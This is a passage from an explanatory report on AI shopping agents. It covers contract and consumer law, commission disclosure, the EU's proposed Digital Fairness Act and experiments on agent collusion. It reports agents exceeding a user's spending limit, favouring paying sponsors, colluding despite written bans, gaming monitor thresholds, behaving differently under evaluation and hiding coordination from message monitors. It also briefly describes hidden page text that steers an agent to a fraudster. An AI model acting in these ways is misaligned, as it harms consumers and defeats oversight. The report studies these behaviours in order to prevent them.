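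The answer might change if Maria's agent disclosed her budget when the shop's agent asked, as buyers' agents sometimes did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The shop's agent would then have received notice of the limit. Under the Act, a contract can be formed without a human reading the messages, but the Act doesn't settle whether a shop knows what a message says when only its software has read it.

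### Can she undo it?

The same Act protects people from some of their own mistakes. Suppose Maria orders from the shop's agent herself and types 11 machines instead of 1. Under the Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error*, she can cancel the order if the shop's software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the machines, and not have used them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can add a confirmation page so that buyers can catch such errors.

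This rule doesn't cover the $430 purchase, because Maria made no error herself and the agent that overspent was her own. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom releases one party from a contract unless the other had reason to know of the mistake. An order for 430 machines to a private flat might give the shop such a reason, but $430 for one machine would not. Poor bargaining isn't a legal mistake, so she couldn't undo the purchase on that ground if the agent had paid $395 for a machine it could have got for $330.

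She has a much better case over the missing grinder. In both America and Europe, goods generally have to match the seller's description, so she should be able to return the machine for a refund. It should make no difference that only her agent read the description.

A consumer in the EU or the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so she could undo either the $430 deal or the $395 one without relying on any of these arguments. She still has to notice the problem in time, and the right doesn't cover hotel rooms or event tickets for a fixed date, which are obvious things to ask an agent to book. American law has no general right to cancel online purchases, so Maria would depend on the shop's returns policy.

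### Who pays for the loss?

If the shop refuses a refund for the missing grinder, it probably can't blame its software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it publishes on its own website.

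The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A shop that rents its agent from a technology company would therefore have to deal with Maria's claim first and then try to recover the money from its supplier. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, although the law it explains is.

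The extra $30 is harder to recover, because the shop may have done nothing wrong in accepting it. Maria's complaint is against her own agent's provider, and it depends largely on the terms she accepted. Such terms commonly limit what the company will pay and tell users to check the output. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 restricts these clauses. A trader must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in a consumer contract. A few lines of code can compare a price with a limit before payment, so a provider that left out this check would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

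*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper that the CMA published alongside its guidance, describes an imaginary service that shops and switches suppliers for its customers. The suggested safeguards include clear accountability, including liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions". The paper presents this as something a good service should have and doesn't cite an existing rule that provides for it.

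An American ruling could even help providers avoid responsibility. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems. This helps users who want to use their own agent at a shop that objects to it. A provider could also cite the ruling to argue that the overspending was Maria's own act. But the court was interpreting a law against computer misuse and didn't decide who pays for an agent's mistakes.

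Anthropic's statement is therefore too sweeping. American law has had rules on contracts between electronic agents for more than 25 years, and even older rules make a shop responsible for its own agent. The statement is closest to the truth about a provider whose agent disobeys its user.

### Disclosing the commission

Maria still doesn't know about the $28 payment, although European law already prohibits hiding such payments in many cases. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices, explains that the directive covers misleading actions and omissions before, during and after a sale. Since 2022 the directive has also banned search results that conceal payment for a higher position. These rules don't depend on whether the results appear as a list or as a paragraph of advice, so they should also cover a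 chatbot's answer.

Applying British law to an agent that looks for the cheapest deals, the CMA says the firm providing the agent should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. In the United States, Arnold & Porter's *How Brands Can Build FTC Compliance Into AI Marketing Campaigns* (2026) finds no single set of rules for AI marketing. It advises companies to treat product recommendations written by AI like any other advertising claim, which means companies need evidence for the recommendations and must disclose relevant business relationships.

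The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, warns AI providers against steering a system's output contrary to what consumers reasonably expect in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the legal test for deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims.

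The FTC (2026) announced the proposal, which isn't mainly about advertising, as a response to undisclosed "ideological objectives" and criticised a Colorado law on AI. But *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) describes the concern as steering towards undisclosed objectives of any kind, including ideological ones. The reasoning applies at least as well to commissions. If a provider promises Maria the best machine for her but ranks machines partly by the commission it earns, it has misled her about something that costs her money.

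Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that honest errors would not by themselves break the rule. The FTC would therefore have to distinguish them from deliberate steering, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* objects that it has no test for this. Steering driven by commissions is easier to test for than steering driven by ideology, because an investigator can vary the payment and keep everything else the same. The FTC can also demand a company's payment records, which an outside auditor can't. The public could comment on the proposal until 31 July, and PYMNTS reports that the agency hasn't said when it will adopt a final version.

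Disclosure also has practical limits. More than half of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' trial chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. If Maria has authorised the purchase and gone to work, she won't see a notice in the chat window until after her agent has paid.

### Europe's proposal for agents that buy

The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers, whether it comes from a shop or from an independent provider. William Fry explains that, on first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

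- She confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
- She confirms only some contracts, according to criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- She does without confirmation.

She could change the setting at any time, and would keep her normal consumer rights even with the third one.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing the contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose the conflict and get Maria's confirmation before going ahead, whatever she has chosen. The agent could then no longer buy the machine that earns its provider $28 without asking her first, even while she was at work.

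This might also give providers that sell convenience a reason to turn down commissions, since only an agent whose provider takes none could buy without interrupting its user. But if most agents keep asking for approval, people may give it without reading the requests, as many do with cookie notices.

Under the proposal, if Maria had asked to confirm anything above $400 and her agent paid $430 without asking, the provider would appear to have broken Article 26. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that consumers would keep their right to sue over unfair practices, so she might be able to claim the $30 difference.

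The special rule would not cover some conflicts. A chatbot that only recommends a machine and leaves Maria to buy it makes no contract, so the general rules on misleading practices would apply instead. The confirmation rule also concerns payments to the agent's provider, but the operator of a shopping tool that the agent consults might earn an affiliate commission while the provider receives nothing. Article 26 does not cover financial services, where commissions are common and the sums can be large.

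The Commission could directly investigate the most serious infringements, which according to Jones Day are those that harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states with two thirds of the EU's population. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. None of this is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states have still to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects users of AI agents well enough.

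### A broker's duty of loyalty

Even under Article 26, a provider could keep recommending whichever machine earns it more, as long as it asked first. A stricter proposal would give it the duty of loyalty that a broker owes a client, which forbids the broker from letting other interests influence the work or secretly profiting from it. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a consultancy had helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo and had taken €10 million from the seller without properly telling the investors. The UK Supreme Court held that this money belonged to the investors.

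The law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties in 2016 for online companies that hold people's personal data. Loyalty would require a shopping agent to give commission no weight, so w would be zero in the simple theory of paid advice. The agent would also have to keep Maria's $400 limit from the seller unless she agreed to reveal it.

The case for a duty of loyalty rests on how little users can check. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and that personalisation can make steering harder to see. A disclosure protects only people who read it and act on it, whereas a duty of loyalty would apply even when the user wasn't supervising the agent. It would also hold software to a standard many human brokers already have to meet. The duty would have to cover the agent's behaviour, not just its instructions, because telling models to serve only the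 customer didn't reliably stop them from favouring sponsors in Wu and colleagues' tests.

One objection is that nobody knows exactly what Maria wants. If she hasn't told her agent that she prefers a quiet machine, a court could hardly decide whether recommending a noisy one was disloyal. This is a serious problem for any duty to find the best product, but it matters less for a ban on favouring whoever pays, because a change in commission shouldn't change the ranking, whatever she prefers.

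For the same reason, a duty of loyalty would not protect her from a mediocre agent. People with the weaker model in Project Deal got worse prices, but nothing suggests that their agents were disloyal. A duty of care would have to set the minimum standard of competence, and that duty would be harder to define.

Loyalty is also difficult when one company acts for both sides. A human broker who represents both buyer and seller normally needs the informed consent of both. OpenAI supplies both agents in its advertising test. It might need to keep the two agents' information separate, and even then both would run on models it had trained.

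Cost is another objection. The provider would have to test every model update for bias and pay for disputes, yet a shopping agent may earn only a dollar from a sale, while an estate agent can earn thousands. The provider would pass some of the cost on to users. In the earlier example, a modest bias cost users 45 cents per purchase. Few people would sue over that amount, but over ten million purchases the losses total $4.5 million, so enforcement would probably fall to regulators and class actions.

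The hardest objection concerns free services. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal, doubting that a company funded by advertising could be loyal to its users while its directors owed duties to shareholders. If a duty of loyalty ended commissions, providers might charge for agents that are now free, and people who couldn't pay would lose access to them.

Handing the commission to the user, as the hotel investors' consultancy had to do, would remove the conflict of interest but not the funding problem. If Maria received the commissions on the two machines compared earlier, the machines would be worth $64 and $76 to her instead of $60 and $48, and the second would be the better choice. The commission would then be a discount for Maria, and the provider would earn nothing from it.

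A provider could instead charge every seller the same fixed sum per sale. If it earned $10 on either machine, it would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and the service could stay free. But the provider would still earn more if Maria bought a machine than if she kept her old one, and it would have a reason to leave out shops that refused to pay.

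## Rules and designs for markets of agents

Fines and damages usually come years after customers have overpaid. A marketplace could act sooner by changing the rules agents trade under or by making their dealings easier to check. Most such proposals are still ideas or early products, but researchers have tested one in a dedicated experiment.

### A market that fines its agents

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tried to stop agents from dividing a market between them. They borrowed the set-up of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms choose how much to make of two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product differs between the firms. The price of a product is

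100 − Q/2

dollars, where Q is the two firms' combined output of it. Under competition, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for $63.33.

The researchers then added a system of rules and penalties, which works as follows:

1. Before trading starts, the system publishes a file of rules that nobody can change during the run. It lists every status a firm can have, from good standing to suspension, and what moves a firm from one status to another.
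2. In each round, an ordinary program checks the public record of output for four warning signs. Both firms may change their output in the same direction at once, their outputs may stay unusually close, one firm may dominate a product, or a firm may specialise heavily.
3. When the signs cross a threshold, a second program applies the next penalty on the published list. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for several rounds.
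4. Two clean rounds in a row earn a firm a credit, which lowers its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions expire.
5. Each agent's prompt shows its own status, its rival's status and how to recover. A permanent log records every penalty with the evidence for it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market without rules and with one where the prompt only prohibited collusion. They ran each version 90 times, pairing GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with a copy of itself and with each of the other two. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how far each firm specialises in one product and dominates it.

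| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The score fell in all six pairings, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine of the 90 runs had no penalty.

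### Why the written ban did so little

The written ban precisely described the forbidden conduct, including specialising in one product and leaving the other to the competitor. It also warned the agents that someone might be monitoring their decisions. However, the same prompt instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and the agents faced no penalty for ignoring the ban. With the ban, Grok-4 Fast's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, Gemini's hardly changed, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

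Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. A penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is what the penalty costs the firm. In this market, two firms that divided the products perfectly would each make 60 units, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800 a round, compared with $1,444 under competition. The extra profit is $356. Suppose the monitor catches them in half of all rounds. A 35% fine then costs each firm $315 a round on average, so colluding still pays. A 75% fine costs $675, and it no longer does. With a written ban alone, S is zero.

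The condition fits the results, but the agents may not have reasoned this way. The notices in their prompts also contained advice to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the clean rounds they still needed. None of the three versions included these notices without the fines. Marketplace operators would want to know how well the notices work alone, since they are much easier to introduce than fines.

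### What the experiment takes for granted

The collusion score measures nearly the same things that the monitor punishes, and neither measures the price customers pay. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The scale counts this as severe collusion, yet a total of 85 units would sell at $57.50, which is less than the competitive price. Profits without rules were also closer to the competitive level than to that of a perfect division. Runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so the two firms together earned at most $3,193 a round, compared with $2,889 under competition and $3,600 under a perfect division. The system clearly reduced specialisation, but it may have done little for customers.

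Smarter agents could also raise prices without triggering most of the warning signs. If each firm cut its output of both products by a quarter, the price would rise to $72.50 and each firm's profit to about $1,588. Their market shares and specialisation would be the same as under competition. Only the check for simultaneous changes could detect the cuts, and the agents could avoid it by staggering them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

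*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends hiding some emergency limits for this reason, specifically those that stop agents from exhausting a shared resource. Secret limits are harder to game, but a firm can't adjust its behaviour to a rule it doesn't know, and it would struggle to contest a penalty.

The experiment also assumes an honest monitor. The monitoring program had no stake in the market, whereas a marketplace that sells its own brand of espresso machine might treat that brand leniently. The program had access to every firm's output, but real sellers give private discounts and rarely publish their output. It also had only two firms to track, in a market whose competitive outcome the researchers could calculate. In a real market, a fine could punish specialisation that is efficient. Suspending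 one of two sellers would also give the other a temporary monopoly.

### Three designs with partial evidence

Shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace* usually took the first offer they received. A marketplace could counter this by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together. But Allouah and colleagues found that position still affected agents' choices when they received a plain text list, so the agent might favour the top offer instead. Shuffling the list would be fair to sellers but wouldn't help Maria much. If four shops offered the same machine at $340, $360, $380 and $400, an agent that always took the top offer would pay $370 on average. For identical products, an ordinary program that sorts offers by total price would do better. Allouah and colleagues also conclude that position bias probably calls for changes in design as well as in the prompt.

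Requiring competitors to use models from different vendors has weaker support. Lee found no reliable reduction in collusion when he mixed vendors, and without rules the mixed pairs in *Institutional AI* had a slightly higher average collusion score than the pairs of copies (3.22 against 2.98). Keppo and colleagues suggest promoting diversity among pricing algorithms and restricting data sharing. In their results, differences in patience and access to data reduced collusion more than differences in model size did. But a regulator can hardly dictate how patient a seller is, and hiding rivals' prices from sellers would also make it harder for an honest seller to undercut them.

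Testing agents in groups before release is better supported, since nearly all the evidence on collusion comes from such tests. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues that agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, because tacit collusion seldom leaves the evidence of conspiracy that courts require. Reid and colleagues propose a shared environment where companies would test their agents together. Without one, a company could test its agent against imitations of the agents it expects to meet, though the result would depend on how good the imitations were.

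Certifying a single model would be of little use, because a model's behaviour depends on which other models are in the market. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers kept prices high alongside DeepSeek sellers, but a lone Gemini seller among three other models did not. With ten models on the market, there are 715 possible groups of four sellers, and testing each 20 times, as Lee did, would take 14,300 runs. The tester would have to repeat them for every new prompt, since the wording also affects prices. A regulator could test only the common combinations and accept that it will miss some.

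Agents might also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Reid and colleagues suggest telling the agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that nobody is watching, while keeping everything else the same. If the agent's prices differ between the two conditions, that would be a reason to distrust the certificate.

### Proving whom an agent works for

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) matches the methods people use against cartels, such as sanctions, audits and rewards for whistleblowers, with measures for agents. Many of these measures require someone to know which agent did what, and for whom. For example, suspending an agent achieves little if its owner can bring it back under a new name.

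A verified identity would tie each agent to a person or company through a digital credential. This would help against impostors, but it would not establish the agent's authority or its user's intent, which Mondaq's *The Identity Problem* distinguishes from identity. When Maria's agent pays $430 despite her $400 limit, the shop can correctly identify the agent without knowing that it has exceeded its authority.

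Existing identity systems are weakest at proving what an agent is authorized to do. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes a November 2026 assessment of government identity systems by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank. She rated them strong at confirming who approved an action and weak at showing that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a particular action lies within an agent's authority was still "to be built". She wants every grant of authority to record who gave it, which acts it permits, its limits, and whether the agent may pass the task on.

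Private companies are working on the same problem for shopping. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, has set up one working group on delegation to agents and another on their payments. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the first, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the second, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Google and Mastercard have contributed designs for recording what a user approved. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase.

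Many newer payment systems are less mature. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the security of agents that trade and pay, mainly those that use blockchains or connect directly to other software. It describes Google's payment protocol as a proposal without a widely adopted implementation, and several other protocols as drafts. The Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo was the most mature of those it compared.

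Mao and colleagues also identify 12 ways an attack on one part of such a system can do damage in another. For example, hidden text on a product page might cause Maria's agent to order from a fraudster. An identity check wouldn't stop the payment, because Maria's agent would be making it with valid permission. Some of the 12 routes rest on confirmed incidents or demonstrations, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that others are more speculative.

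One remedy is to hold the payment in escrow until a separate "evaluator" agent confirms that the delivery matches the agreement. But attackers can then target the evaluator, and a tracking number isn't enough for it to check whether a delivered coffee machine has a grinder.

Airlines differ on whether to allow unidentified agents. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that United said in November 2026, after unintended purchases and account changes, that it would block unauthorised agents. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible. The article covers a presentation by Indicio, which sells digital credentials and so has an interest in making other approaches look inadequate.

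Its privacy warnings are still sensible. If Maria's agent shows every shop the same key, the shops can combine their records and track her across them. If they check the agent against a central list instead, the company that runs the list learns about every purchase. It could also charge for each check, and an outage could stop all of its users' agents from shopping. Small shops would probably have to rely on a payment company's system, and Reid and colleagues warn that incompatible identity systems could lock businesses into one vendor.

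Credentials could also protect information during bargaining. As Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* explains, a buyer's agent could prove that it has authority to pay a given price without revealing its limit. The shop would learn that Maria can pay $380, but not that her limit is $400. But a shop that can ask repeatedly could try $390, $400 and $410 and find the limit from the first refusal. The system would have to restrict how often a shop can ask, or let it ask only after both sides have agreed on a price.

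### Registers of agents and records of their deals

A register could show which company deployed each agent and which model and version the agent used. A marketplace could keep one for its own sellers, or a competition authority for a whole industry. The register would give investigators and researchers a record of which language models are in use, which they now lack, though it wouldn't prevent collusion by itself.

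The register should probably not be public. If every shop knew which model its rivals used, it could buy the same one and practise against it, which might make high prices easier to sustain. Registration need not be much work for small shops if the software vendor files the details for them, but a shop that has built its own agent would have to file them itself.

Registers don't record what the agents agreed, so firms would also have to keep the messages, offers and instructions behind each deal and let regulators see them when necessary. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* lists compulsory logs and audit trails among the possible responses to collusion. The same records could settle ordinary disputes, such as whether the shop's agent promised Maria a grinder.

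When two companies' agents make a deal, each company normally holds only its own half of the record. Reid and colleagues propose that each sign its half with a digital key and that both use a shared log that reveals any later alteration. A signature shows only that the company vouched for an entry, not that the entry is true, but investigators could compare the two halves.

The American Arbitration Association is working on a related standard, the Legal Context Protocol, with partners that include Google, IBM and Wayfair. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, the protocol lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, governing law and dispute procedure. This would help Maria's claim against the shop, but it was not designed to expose a cartel, whose members have no dispute to bring to an arbitrator.

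Negotiation logs are far more sensitive than a register. Maria's log may contain her budget and her reason for wanting the machine, and the shop's may contain its lowest price. A central archive of these logs would be valuable to thieves, and a leak to competitors could help them coordinate. It would be safer for firms to keep the logs and deposit only a digital fingerprint of each file with an independent body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents but would make later changes detectable, though not anything a firm left out from the start.

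### Public profiles of shopping agents

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that describe how each shopping agent chooses, without ranking the agents. A profile would show how strongly the agent responds to position, price, ratings and labels. Either the developer or an independent evaluator could run the tests. In their mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of 65% with GPT-4.1, 92% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Maria knew this, she might tell her agent to ignore badges or choose a different agent.

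The tests use invented shoppers, so they don't expose anyone's private data. They also reveal few trade secrets, because outsiders can already measure most of these preferences by giving an agent enough shopping tasks. A profile based on 500 pages in each of eight product categories requires 4,000 choices per model. Updates can change an agent's preferences, so a profile could soon be out of date without new tests. A large developer could easily afford to repeat the tests after every update, but a small one might not be able to.

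Sellers would read the profiles too. A shop that learned how much a badge was worth could spend money on earning the badge instead of lowering its price. Large sellers can already run such tests privately, so publication might give small ones the same information. The profile would also miss any bias due to commissions unless the developer let the evaluator vary the payments. The evaluator would also have to test the product that consumers actually use, not just the model's API.

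### Looking for collusion in private

Investigators can collect posted prices without asking anyone, but agents that bargain in private may leave no such evidence. PYMNTS gives the example of agents negotiating over the last seat on a flight. If four travellers' agents agreed that only one of them would bid, the airline would sell the seat cheaply and see only weak demand. The agents might keep no record of their conversation, or use expressions that people couldn't understand.

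*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that reading pricing agents' stated reasoning can't reliably detect collusion, and suggests two additional checks. One is to test statistically whether prices stay above the competitive level, but this needs data on the whole market and may not show which agent was responsible. The other is to ask an agent what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as a rival cutting its price to $350, and compare its answers with the reasons it gave for its actual prices. This takes a lot of computing power, and an agent that recognised the test might change its answers.

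Competition authorities have long used statistical screens to decide which markets to investigate, and *Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) considers how to adapt them to algorithms. False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 markets and 100 of them have a cartel. A screen that catches 90% of the cartels and wrongly flags 5% of the other markets would find 90 cartels and raise 495 false alarms. The authority could use these results to choose where to look, but automatic fines would mostly hit honest firms, and small shops would find it hardest to pay for a defence.

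For private deals, the authority would first need the negotiation logs, which could expose personal information and trade secrets. Marketplaces could give it less to read by making agents bargain through a form with fields for the price, delivery date and returns policy. Reid and colleagues recommend structured messages like these because they leave agents less room to collude openly. Agents could still hide a signal in the numbers, for example by offering $380.07. The form would also prevent Maria's agent from asking whether the grinder is noisy.

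Reid and colleagues also warn developers against training agents to satisfy a program that monitors their messages. The agents might keep coordinating but stop writing about it.

### Who could impose the rules

A company that profits from collusion has little reason to look for it in its own agents. Reid and colleagues therefore want shared rules to make monitoring compulsory for everyone in a market. They also point out that no single body can set such rules on the open internet.

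Model developers could change the behaviour of millions of agents with one update, and they are best placed to publish bias profiles and check payments against a user's limit. But a developer sees only its own customers' side of a deal when the other side uses another company's model. It also has little control over an open model once a shop runs it on its own computers.

A marketplace can observe all its sellers and suspend them, so it could introduce registers, logs and deadlines for offers without waiting for a new law. But its interests may differ from its customers'. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it may benefit from moderately higher prices, and if it sells its own products, its rivals' logs would be very useful to it. It could also use security rules as a pretext for excluding agents that send shoppers elsewhere.

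Standards bodies can make identities and logs work across companies, but they can't normally force anyone to adopt a standard. Their work is also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for views on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 responses. In November it was still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to tell an agent from a person and how to confirm that someone has delegated a task to it, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Many of the companies that write these standards also sell agents or payment services, so small firms have reason to watch the cost of compliance.

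Governments can make such standards compulsory. China has announced a national standard for connecting agents that includes a common identity system, and Estonia plans to give agents digital identities. Registering agents wouldn't by itself stop them from fixing prices. If the two shops that charge $400 for Maria's machine sell only through their own websites and use different models, no marketplace or developer oversees them both. A public authority could order both shops to keep their agents' records, but it would first have to find out that they use agents.
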